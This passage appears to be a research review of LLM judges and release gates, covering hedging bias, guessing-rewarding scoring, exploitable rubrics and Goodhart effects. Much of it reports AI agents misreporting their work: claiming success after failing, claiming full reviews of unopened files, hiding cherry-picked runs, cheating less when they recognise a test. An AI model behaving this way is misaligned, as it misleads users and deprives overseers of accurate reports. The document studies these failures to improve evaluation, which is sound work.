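Access to evidence helps only if the judge relies on what it finds. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two runs of a judge that could use tools to inspect a database migration. In both runs, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly. In one run, it had also received a false note from a supposed expert who had screened the work, and it deferred to the expert and failed the migration with a score of 0.70. Without the note, it gave a score of 0.99. A single example can't show how often judges overrule facts they have verified.

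Google issued guidance on auditing LLM judges in October 2026. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, a trade-press report, the guidance has three parts:

- **Stability.** The developer runs the judge several times on the same output and measures how much the score varies. Large swings suggest an ambiguous rubric.
- **Agreement with people.** The developer compares the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, as Cohen's kappa does.
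- **Several judges.** Separate judges each score one criterion, such as accuracy or tone, and at least two different models grade each output.

Giving each criterion its own judge addresses what Google calls a halo effect, in which polished writing raises the scores for unrelated qualities. This should stop good prose from indirectly raising the accuracy score, but a judge asked only about accuracy still needs something to check the claims against. The other checks also have gaps. The two consistent but biased judges in the tests by Norman and colleagues would have passed the stability check. Comparing different models can expose an error that only one of them makes, but Lukassen and colleagues found that the same prompts caused errors in both LLM judges and typed decision models. Google's list is much stronger when a developer adds the tests that pad, reorder and restyle the judge's inputs.

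### How hedging changes a verdict

An honest report sometimes has to state how certain its claims are, and doing so can lower its score even when the judge is given the right answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that varies expressions of certainty while holding correctness fixed. The researchers took 2,000 answers to factual questions that people had already marked as right or wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice, once with a confident phrase, such as "I am confident that", and once with a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but". People then checked that the edits read naturally. The judges received the question, the answer and a reference answer, and decided whether the answer was correct.

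The next table gives the share of 844 correct answers, all originally written by GPT-4, that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Confident phrase | Plain wording | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90.1% | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.4% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.9% | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 92.7% | 73.7% |

Four of the five judges scored plain wording highest. Adding "certainly" did not raise scores and usually lowered them slightly, so these judges rewarded answers for leaving out doubt rather than for sounding emphatic. A writer is more likely to leave out doubt without noticing than to add emphasis without noticing.

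Hedging also made GPT-4o reject more wrong answers, up from 82.1% to 88.6%, but its rejection rate for correct answers rose much more, from 7.3% to 26.3%. If a new version hedges more often but is equally accurate, the judge will reject more of its reports, and a gate that corrects for judge errors using old error rates will count the extra rejections as a drop in quality.

In a second test, each judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair. GPT-4o was right 93.3% of the time when both answers used plain wording and 88.3% when only the correct one was hedged. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 77.0% and 46.8%, so hedging the correct answer made it choose the wrong one more often than the right one.

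Wording barely affected the human graders in the EMBER experiment. Nine people each marked 100 answers, three people per wording, and their accuracy was 87.3% with plain wording, 87.3% with confident phrases and 87.0% with hedges. This seems to conflict with *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), according to which human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers and models trained on their choices learn the same preference. The difference in tasks probably explains the different results. The EMBER graders had a reference answer and had to decide whether another answer matched it. Someone choosing the better of two answers without a reference has much more reason to be swayed by confidence.

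EMBER's most dramatic result shows that hedges can outweigh a real difference in quality, though the judge was right to mark down some of the hedged answers. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. They added the hedges whether or not GPT-4o had any reason for doubt, and a reader would be right to prefer "5,000 milliseconds" to "5,000 milliseconds, but I'm not completely certain".

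All five judges are old by late-2026 standards, and larger models were generally less affected. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the newest judges. *Grounded but Not Immune*, from November 2026, still lists a penalty for uncertainty among the known biases of judges, but it cites an earlier publication for this and did not test it. A current judge may well be better at recognising that a hedged answer is correct when it has a reference answer. That would not solve the problem for research reports, which seldom have a reference answer, or for rubrics that give no credit for admitting doubt.

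### Why guessing pays under ordinary grading

Even an unbiased judge can discourage honesty if the scoring rule rewards guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models with students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 20% sure of an answer expects 0.2 points from guessing and zero from leaving it blank. Guessing gives a higher expected score whenever there is any chance of being right.

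Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge. Model A admits when it is unsure, and Model B always guesses. Suppose both know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and a guess is right 20% of the time. On a test that counts only correct answers, A scores 70 and B scores 76, even though B has also made 24 false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who optimise for such tests teach their models to guess when unsure, and that this is a main reason models still state falsehoods with confidence after training meant to prevent it.

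Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the instructions. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k, then someone who is right with probability p should answer only if

p − (1 − p)k > 0, or p > k / (1 + k).

The grader sets k at 3 to make a model answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Model A would still score 70, while Model B would fall to 76 − 72 = 4. Kalai and colleagues want this change in the main benchmarks that developers already compete on. Adding a few tests for false statements would have little influence as long as those benchmarks reward guessing.

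The argument is strongest for questions with an answer key, where the grader catches every error. A judge grading research reports may miss most errors, which would greatly raise the penalty needed.

### When a flat assertion beats a hedge

For example, a writer who is 60% sure of a claim might earn 1 point for asserting it flatly and 0.5 for hedging it. This example assumes the judge detects a false claim 30% of the time, which is higher than the catch rates below 25% mentioned earlier. A detected error lowers the score by L points, including the point the claim would have earned.

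The claim is false with probability 0.4, and the judge detects a false claim with probability 0.3, so a writer who asserts it loses L points 12% of the time. Asserting therefore scores 1 − 0.12L on average, which exceeds the 0.5 for hedging unless L is greater than about 4.2. If a detected error loses only its own point, asserting scores 0.88, and a writer who cares only about the score has no reason to hedge.

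For a writer who is right with probability p, a judge that detects false claims at rate d and a hedge worth h points, asserting pays unless

L > (1 − h) / ((1 − p) × d).

With h = 0 and d = 1, this becomes the exam rule from Kalai and colleagues, except that L includes the lost point and so equals k + 1. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Penalty above which hedging pays |
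|---|---|
| 60% sure, 30% detection, hedge worth 0.5 | 4.2 |
| Detection rises to 90% | 1.4 |
| Hedge worth 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Writer is 90% sure | 16.7 |
| Writer knows the claim is false | 1.7 |

The last row is the most troubling because it requires a penalty of 1.7, and a rubric that only withholds the point for a detected error has a penalty of 1. Under that rubric, asserting a claim known to be false earns 0.7 points on average, while an honest hedge earns 0.5. The second and third rows show that a developer can lower the necessary penalty by helping the judge detect errors, for example by showing it the sources, or by giving more credit for a hedge that the evidence justifies.

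The model treats claims as separate and assumes the writer knows the scoring rule. An assistant that has never seen the judge does not make this calculation, but the rule still gives higher scores to versions that happen to assert more.

### When the rubric itself demands certainty

Developers increasingly use language models to write rubrics, because each question may need its own. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether such rubrics reward honesty when a question has no honest definite answer. They built 169 tasks, each with a small set of documents and a question that called for a conclusion the documents didn't support. The evidence was too thin, the sources conflicted, or the question assumed something false. Each task had a certificate listing what an honest answer had to acknowledge and which claims it could not make.

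The test had four steps:

1. A model wrote a rubric from the question and the documents, without seeing the certificate.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, read the rubric and wrote an answer to maximise its score.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, applied the rubric to this answer and to an honest one.
4. A verifier, again Claude Opus 5, checked the attacker's answer against the certificate.

A rubric failed if the attacker's answer violated the certificate and still scored at least as high as the honest answer. Across 150 tasks, rubrics from eleven models failed 8% to 26% of the time.

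In one task, a user demanded the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, as a single percentage with no hedging. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence for hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave 15 points for a single number, 15 for expressing no uncertainty and 20 for answering 0.0% on prevention, on the reasoning that no trials means no effect. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest answer, that the documents support no such number, scored 36. The judge followed the rubric, so a less biased model would not have helped.

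Qin and colleagues made a related mistake in a task about vitamin D. An early certificate accepted the answer "No, it does not reduce mortality", although the evidence was too weak to support either a yes or a no. They corrected the certificate to treat unsupported denials as violations too.

They also selected 45 hard tasks on which rubrics from at least two of three reference models had failed. Failure rates ran from 36% to 98%. The selection makes these rates much higher than they would be on ordinary tasks, so the comparison with better rubrics is more useful. When the rubrics followed the certificates, none of the 45 failed, so a judge can reward an honest non-answer if its instructions describe one. Adding a general reminder to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate for three models, from 36% to 22%, 42% to 36% and 67% to 49%, though chance could explain the first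 two changes.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the verifier. On one set of 45 tasks, with the same rubrics, answers and scores, 33% of the rubrics failed when Claude Opus 5 checked for violations, compared with 76% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 67% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The 8% to 26% range comes from Claude Opus 5, the most lenient of the three. The attacker had also read the rubric, so the range describes how often a determined writer could exploit it. An assistant that never sees the rubric might do so less often.

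### Hedging to avoid being wrong

Rewarding expressions of doubt also creates a loophole, because vague text is hard to prove false. "Some studies suggest that the policy may have affected employment in certain regions" would pass almost any fact check. If a judge gives half a point for every hedged claim, an assistant can score 50 points by writing 100 such sentences without finding any information about the policy.

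Hedging words are weak evidence of real doubt. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews evidence that models' expressions of uncertainty do not reliably track their internal confidence. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) distinguishes performed hesitancy from genuine marking of uncertainty, and notes that earlier work on detecting hedges did not. A judge that awards points for phrases such as "may" and "it is possible that" cannot tell the two apart.

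Heavy penalties for flagged claims encourage writers to hedge everything. In a hypothetical report with 100 claims, 50 are well supported and 50 are doubtful. A careful writer asserts the first 50, of which 48 are true, and hedges the rest. A second writer hedges all 100, so readers can't tell which claims they can rely on. The judge detects 30% of false assertions but also wrongly flags 5% of true ones, so it flags about three of the careful writer's claims. With a penalty of 4.2 per flag, the careful writer scores about 62 and the second writer 50. With a penalty of 16.7, the careful writer's score drops to about 25, while the second writer's stays at 50.

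Qin and colleagues guarded against this by adding 48 tasks that have a definite, supported answer, 36 of which look like traps. Each task comes with a correct answer, a confident wrong answer and an unnecessary refusal, so that a rubric that merely rewards caution can be detected. The report-writing assistant's developer can do the same by including test questions that the sources clearly answer, and checking that the judge marks down reports that hedge on them.

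## When AI agents report on their own work

The report-writing assistant also makes claims about its own work. If a user asks for a review of 40 studies, the report may state that the assistant read all 40. The assistant is an agent, a language model that uses tools such as web search to complete a task in many steps, and its software logs each step. A developer can check the claim against the log without knowing anything about the subject.

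Suppose the log shows that the assistant opened only 25 of the 40 studies. If the assistant discloses this in its report, the user knows what is missing. Giving conclusions without mentioning the other 15 is an omission, and claiming to have read all 40 is overclaiming.

Other checks look at the result instead of the work. When a customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a flight, the airline's database shows whether the agent did so. If the flight is still booked, an agent that reports a cancellation has produced a false success, while one that tells the customer it could not cancel has produced an honest failure.

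### False success in customer service

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 recorded conversations between agents and simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The recordings come from tau2-bench, a public benchmark that checks whether the database ended up in the required state. In 1,730 conversations, it did not. Advani sorted these failures by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot". By this method, the agent claimed success in 36% of the failures and admitted failure in 44%, and the rest were unclear.

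The share of failures that were false successes depended heavily on the model. It was 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Qwen3-Max-Thinking often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Almost half of the airline and shop failures were false successes, compared with only 3% of the telecom failures. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the system, which may have discouraged false claims or exposed them before the conversation ended. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on 15 false successes in one setting.

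A second benchmark, AppWorld, has agents do errands in email, shopping and payment apps. When an agent finishes, it records "success" or "fail" in a database, so labeling its claim does not depend on its wording. Advani studied 1,879 failed runs with such a record, and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) the agent had recorded "success". The 1,879 runs come from two of the four agent designs, because the other two never recorded "fail".

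According to the published counts, the two designs recorded "success" 2,014 times, and about 71% of those records were false. All 454 of their "fail" records were true.

### How LLM judges graded the same runs

Advani then asked five LLM judges whether the customer-service agents had completed their tasks. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence, which Advani combined into a failure score. Advani reports the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

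Each judge ran with five prompts. Three differed in what the judge saw: the full conversation, the conversation without the agent's last message, or only the customer's requests and the tool results. The other two gave it the full conversation with instructions to work through a checklist or go turn by turn.

| Judge | AUROC with the full conversation | Best AUROC under any of the five prompts |
|---|---|---|
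| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.545 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.538 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.573 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 |

No combination exceeded 0.65. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best when it could not see the agent's last message. Giving it the benchmark's own list of required actions produced 0.632, so missing task information was not the main problem. The comparison used roughly 200 conversations, which puts the 95% interval around 0.640 at about 0.56 to 0.72.

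The judges recognised failures much more easily when the agent admitted them. When Advani paired an admitted failure with one the agent had reported as a success, the judges gave the admitted failure the higher failure score in 70% to 82% of pairs. Advani describes this as the opposite of the truth, which goes too far, because both agents had failed and a perfect judge would score them equally. But the difference matters for a release gate. Suppose two versions each fail 20 of 100 tasks, and one admits every failure while the other always claims success. A judge that catches 18 of the admitted failures and 6 of the concealed ones would report failure rates of 18% and 6%.

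Advani attributes the difference to confident closing language. This can only be part of the explanation, because the pattern persisted when the judges could not see the last message and even when they saw none of the agent's words. An honest failure probably leaves other traces, such as a call to the tool that transfers the customer to a person.

### Testing the case for simple classifiers

Simple text classifiers did far better than the judges. They count words and word pairs and learn from labelled runs which of these are associated with false success. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on customer-service tasks absent from the training data, and one of 0.95 on AppWorld, where they read the sequence of calls to the apps. Advani recommends using them to choose which runs a person should review.

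The 0.83 probably overstates their performance. A customer-service run counts as a false success only if its last message matches a pattern such as "has been" or "successfully" and contains no admission of failure. Real successes do not have to meet that condition. The classifier's most useful features include "has been", "successfully" and "refund of", so it partly relearns the rule that produced the labels.

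Advani tested for this. Removing the 30 strongest features barely changed the AUROC, but hundreds of related words remained. A classifier trained without the last message still reached an AUROC of 0.924, which is better evidence. However, the same tasks seem to have been allowed in both the training and test data, so the classifier could have learned which tasks agents usually fail. With the last message included, the AUROC dropped from 0.94 to 0.83 when the test tasks were not in the training data. It fell below 0.71 when a classifier was trained on airline conversations and tested on shop conversations, or the reverse.

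All 1,879 AppWorld runs had failed, so the classifier's 0.95 measures how well it separates agents that recorded a failure from agents that recorded a success. A developer who wants to know whether a task succeeded learns little from it. The low judge scores on AppWorld, at most 0.54, are equally uninformative, because a perfect judge would have marked every run as failed with full confidence and scored 0.5.

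Advani also reports that a classifier flagging 10% of runs finds 72% of the false successes, while the best judge finds 13%. This comparison is unfair because the published precision figures imply that the two test sets had very different shares of false successes. Of the judge's flags, 58% were correct, so the false successes it caught made up 5.8% of its test set. If those were 13% of all the false successes, then false successes made up about 45% of the set. Even a perfect judge flagging 10% of that set would find at most 22% of them. The same calculation for the classifier gives a set with 7% false successes, where flagging 10% of runs could catch them all. AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, so this problem does not affect the gap between 0.64 and 0.83.

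Neither method works well when the wording changes. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the last messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of completion, which turned all 50 into false successes. The classifier rated only 10 of them more likely than not to be false successes.

The newest of the five judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and current models may do better. The study is good evidence that those judges missed false successes when they read a transcript without access to the database. It is weaker evidence for replacing judges with word counts, particularly at a company whose agents do different work from those in the study.

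### Reviews of files that agents never opened

More recent models also misreport their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a set of five long but feasible review tasks. The agents had to audit a billing service, check an infrastructure configuration, decide whether a payments service could ship, vet 240 mathematical proofs and plan a software team's work from 519 documents. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. They also prompted the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews.

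Twelve models completed 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of them, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though a single line from a file was enough to count it as opened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent wrote a misleading report that either claimed a full review or did not disclose the unopened files.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
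| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Skipped files and did not disclose it | 213 | 42% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 409 | 58% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. A report can also mislead more subtly, by leaving something out. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra accurately reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but left out that it had opened only 136 of them. Compiling a file does not show the model its contents.

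Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file, mostly because they had not read the evidence. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the lines that revealed it, and 2% of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted skipping files missed even more defects, so the false claim did not cause the extra misses. The false claim does its harm afterwards, because a user who believes it has no reason to check the files the agent skipped.

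The models misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 explicitly overclaimed in only 10% of its incomplete runs but did not disclose the gap in another 66%. Claude Opus 5 overclaimed in 59% and had no omissions. Grok-4.6 therefore wrote misleading reports more often, in 76% of incomplete runs compared with 59%, but a developer who counted only explicit false claims would rank it as by far the more honest of the two.

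These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues built large, nested collections of files because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models. An agent that reviews ten files would probably overclaim much less often.

### Why the OverclaimBench judge is easier to trust

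OverclaimBench also relies on an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, but gives it a much easier job than Advani's judges had. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before any run, code finds the lines in each file that appear in no other file.
2. After the run, code searches everything the agent's tools returned for those lines and lists the files that the agent did and did not open.
3. If the agent opened every file, code assigns the label and no judge is involved.
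4. Otherwise the judge receives the agent's report together with the list, and decides whether the report admits the gap, leaves it out or claims a full review.

The judge compares the agent's statement with a measured fact and doesn't have to infer what the agent did, so a confident tone is no reason to accept a false claim.

Smyth and colleagues had the judge grade each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times. All eight verdicts agreed in 91% of runs, and most of the disagreements were about whether a report had overclaimed or merely omitted the gap. The judge is therefore consistent, but the researchers report no comparison with human labels, so readers can't tell how often its consistent verdicts are wrong. The judge also graded Anthropic's own models. The main risk is borderline wording, as when one agent wrote that it had "evaluated the 210 issue packets" after opening 24 of 519 files.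 The judge labelled that an omission, but a stricter reader might call it a false claim.

Giving a judge raw evidence is less effective than giving it a measurement. In *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 233 agent tasks, the judge saw a summary of the agent's steps and the files it had produced, but still sometimes gave points for empty outputs or for runs in which the agent had done nothing of substance. The researchers wrote fixed rules to flag suspicious scores and sent those cases to a second judge from another model family. This audit cancelled 143 scores across 9,218 runs. That is only 1.6%, but many of the runs had no judge, and the rules could not flag failures that looked plausible.

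### Research write-ups and apparent success

A misleading report is harder to detect when each of its sentences is true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two agents had to invent a better method for training language models, using 3,000 GPU-hours each. Their methods were compared with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5's did not improve performance.

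Both write-ups suggested otherwise. The agents repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results. Picking the best of several runs can make even a useless method look good, just as picking the best of many judge prompts inflates agreement with experts. The logs show that both models recognised this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's did not mention them. Both also described their methods as new and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on.

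Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all such research carefully. Two agents on one task are too few to show how common the problem is, but a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did something similar. It based its method on part of the human method, which it had probably memorised, and did not mention the source.

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking" in his April 2026 Redwood Research essay, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He describes agents that stop early, skip the parts where failure would be most visible and finish with a long list of accomplishments. When he asked them directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they usually admitted they had not.

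He observed that write-ups sometimes convinced a reviewing model that an agent had achieved something it had not, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating. AI reviewers' ratings could also be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs in which the agent cheated accomplished less but looked better. A release gate that relied on such ratings could therefore select the worse version.

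The essay draws on Greenblatt's own experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually hard tasks, and contains no error rates. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks as hard for future models as his were for these. OverclaimBench, published five months later, supports his claim that models report unfinished work as finished, and finds the same behaviour in other companies' models.

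Human reviewers can also be misled by an agent's explanation of its own work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post about a few days of testing, describes running Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offered an obvious way to cheat. An automatic grader marked some solutions as cheating. After skimming the model's explanations, peralice thought the grader was wrong, but the numbers in the explanations differed from those in the code in ways that changed what the solution did. If human raters label a calibration set from an agent's explanations alone, they can record a judge's correct flags as false alarms.

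### False completion claims in system cards

Leading developers now track this behaviour. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims". In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic also acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents it assigns parts of a task, without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding traffic. The two companies' figures are not comparable, because Anthropic's score depends on the test tasks it chose, while OpenAI's count depends on what its monitoring of real traffic catches.

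Greenblatt found the models he used much less honest about their work than Anthropic's system cards had led him to expect. He thinks his unusual tasks explain part of the difference, and that Anthropic may have fitted its models too closely to its own measures.

Models may also behave better in a test they recognise. When peralice added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark, Fable 5.2's cheating rate on a task fell from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The test measured cheating, not false reporting, but a developer's own tests could also understate false reporting if the model recognises that it is being tested.

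A published rate also depends on its denominator. In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the use of subagents. Requiring them raised the misleading share of incomplete reviews from 81% to 94%, but the misleading share of all reviews fell from 46% to about 31% because only 195 of 600 reviews were incomplete, down from 342. The share of all reviews is more useful for a release decision because it measures how often a user would receive a misleading report, while the share of incomplete reviews is more useful for finding out whether a model discloses gaps in its work.

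### Does graded training cause false reports?

Training could produce false reports if the grader sees the report but not the work. An agent that admits to reading 25 of 40 studies would then score lower than one that did the same work and claimed all 40, and training would reinforce the false claim. Some judges are also biased against hedged wording, which would add to the effect. Greenblatt suspects that poor grading of hard-to-check tasks is the main cause. Smyth and colleagues consider the idea plausible but did not test it.

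The strongest evidence concerns a related question: whether training makes models respond more to what they believe a grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a long reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

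The researchers changed the model's beliefs through training because it might have recognised a test if they had used the prompt. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using it.

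| Copy of the model | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. It also grew in a second task, where the model could get ahead by falsifying reports to a regulator. In separate tests of coding style, the model's response to the grader's preferences grew during training, while its choices between users, leadership and the law changed much less. This is evidence against the possibility that the later copy had simply learned the documents better.

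Højmark and colleagues therefore give good evidence that this training run made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. They do not show that o3's real graders rewarded false reports. The experiment covers one run, and the released o3 had further training. The 9% result also suggests that the same tendency can favour honesty when a model believes honesty is rewarded.

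Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed o3's false statements about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that change, and 94% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. The training may have taught them to admit when a task is impossible but not when they have skipped tedious work. We can't tell how much it helped without versions of the same models that lacked this training.

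Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could have failed. The grader may have been unable to tell finished work from a claim of finished work, and so rewarded false claims. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, and so never learned whether the work or the report mattered. The remedy for the first problem is a grader that can see the log, and the remedy for the second is longer and more tedious training tasks.

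Some false reports may have little to do with rewards. In the proof task, models that approved a flawed proof restated the flawed step in its correct, familiar form, apparently without noticing the change. An agent can also repeat a subagent's false claim in good faith.

In the AppWorld records, however, agents often recorded success after failing but never recorded failure after succeeding. Honest confusion should produce errors in both directions, so the agents seem to lean systematically towards claiming success. The AppWorld models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, came out before o3, so this lean does not require the kind of training that Højmark and colleagues studied. It may come from earlier training on human approval, or from human-written text in which people mostly describe tasks they finished.

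A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same long tasks, with a grader that sees only the final report for one copy and the full log for the other. If grading from the report alone causes overclaiming, the first copy should overclaim more often than the second on new tasks.

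## Choosing and revising versions by judge score

A judge's score can shape an assistant even if nobody trains on it. If a version of the report-writing assistant fails the gate, its developers might rewrite the instructions or change a search setting, then resubmit it. They may also prepare several versions at once and submit the one that scored best in their own tests. Either way, they keep the changes that raised the score and drop the rest, which training also does, but faster.

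### Quality, bias and noise

A version's measured score has three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

For the report-writing assistant, the score could be the percentage of reports the judge passes, and true quality the percentage a careful reader would accept. Noise is error due to luck, such as which questions were in the test and how the assistant worded its reports. It changes when the developer repeats the test with fresh reports. Bias is the error that remains however many reports the judge grades, such as extra credit for length.

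*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a judge's bias distorts the choice between versions only when it affects them differently, for example because one version writes longer reports.

### The luckiest of twenty versions

Suppose the developers make 20 versions, none better than the one in service, and the gate requires a gain of 3 points. The noise in each measured gain has a standard deviation of 2 points, roughly what a test of 200 reports produces when the judge rejects 10% of them.

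A single version passes if its noise exceeds 1.5 standard deviations, which happens 6.7% of the time. If the noise is independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is

1 − (1 − 0.067)²⁰ ≈ 75%.

On average, the best of the 20 scores about 3.7 points higher than the old version, although it is no better. The same problem arises when a team tests versions one at a time. If it keeps revising and resubmitting, it has a 50% chance of passing the gate by its tenth attempt with a version that is no better than the old one.

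Real versions differ in quality, so choosing by score helps somewhat. If true quality varies between versions with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring of 20 versions shows an average gain of about 4.2 points, of which 0.8 is real. Grading that version again on new reports would reveal most of the overestimate.

Retesting the winner with the same judge does not remove the judge's bias. Suppose the developer grades so many reports that the noise disappears, but the bias varies between versions with a standard deviation of 2 points. If bias is unrelated to quality, the winner again appears to gain about 4.2 points, of which 0.8 is real, but this time every retest also gives about 4.2.

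### Variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a hypothetical regulator who cannot observe the real goal and so admits anything whose score reaches a threshold, as a release gate does. The paper identifies four ways that selection or intervention can break the link between the score and the goal.

| Variant | How the link breaks | Example for the report-writing assistant |
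|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects errors in the score | The winning version was lucky |
| Extremal | Selection reaches unusual cases where the old relationship fails | Longer reports were better up to 10 pages, but the top-scoring version writes 40 |
| Causal | Someone raises the score in a way that does not affect the goal | Developers add headings because good reports tended to have them |
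| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the score | A team with a bonus for shipping learns which phrases get reports passed |

The regressional variant affects every imperfect score, but a developer who knows the size of the noise can allow for it, as in the example where 0.8 of 4.2 points was real. The extremal variant is harder to foresee. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional variant to interpolating within known data and the extremal variant to extrapolating beyond it.

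A numerical example by Wahi shows how extremal selection can do harm. A system writes several candidates and returns the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n selection. It has five possible outputs. The best has a true quality of 0.90, scores 0.80 and appears 16% of the time. Two rarer outputs score 0.92 and 1.00, but their true quality is only 0.40 and 0.10, and the worse of the two appears 0.5% of the time. The method's average results follow from these figures and those for the other two outputs.

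| Candidates per answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Selecting by judge score from eight candidates more than doubles the true quality, but selecting from 100 nearly always returns one of the two overrated outputs and leaves users slightly worse off than no selection. Validation could easily miss this problem, because a calibration set of 100 random outputs has a 61% chance of omitting the most overrated output.

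Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as selection gets stronger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how common very large errors in the score are. It may therefore be more dangerous to select versions with a judge that is occasionally wildly wrong than with one that is often slightly wrong.

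### When overall agreement hides poor choices

A judge can agree fairly well with a reference score and still be poor at picking the best of several answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this on 5,000 Chatbot Arena questions, each with four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The reference scores came with the dataset, and Landesberg calls them a proxy for true quality too.

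Over all the answers, the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47. Among answers to the same question, it was 0.27. Landesberg measured the practical value of the judge's choices as

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice),

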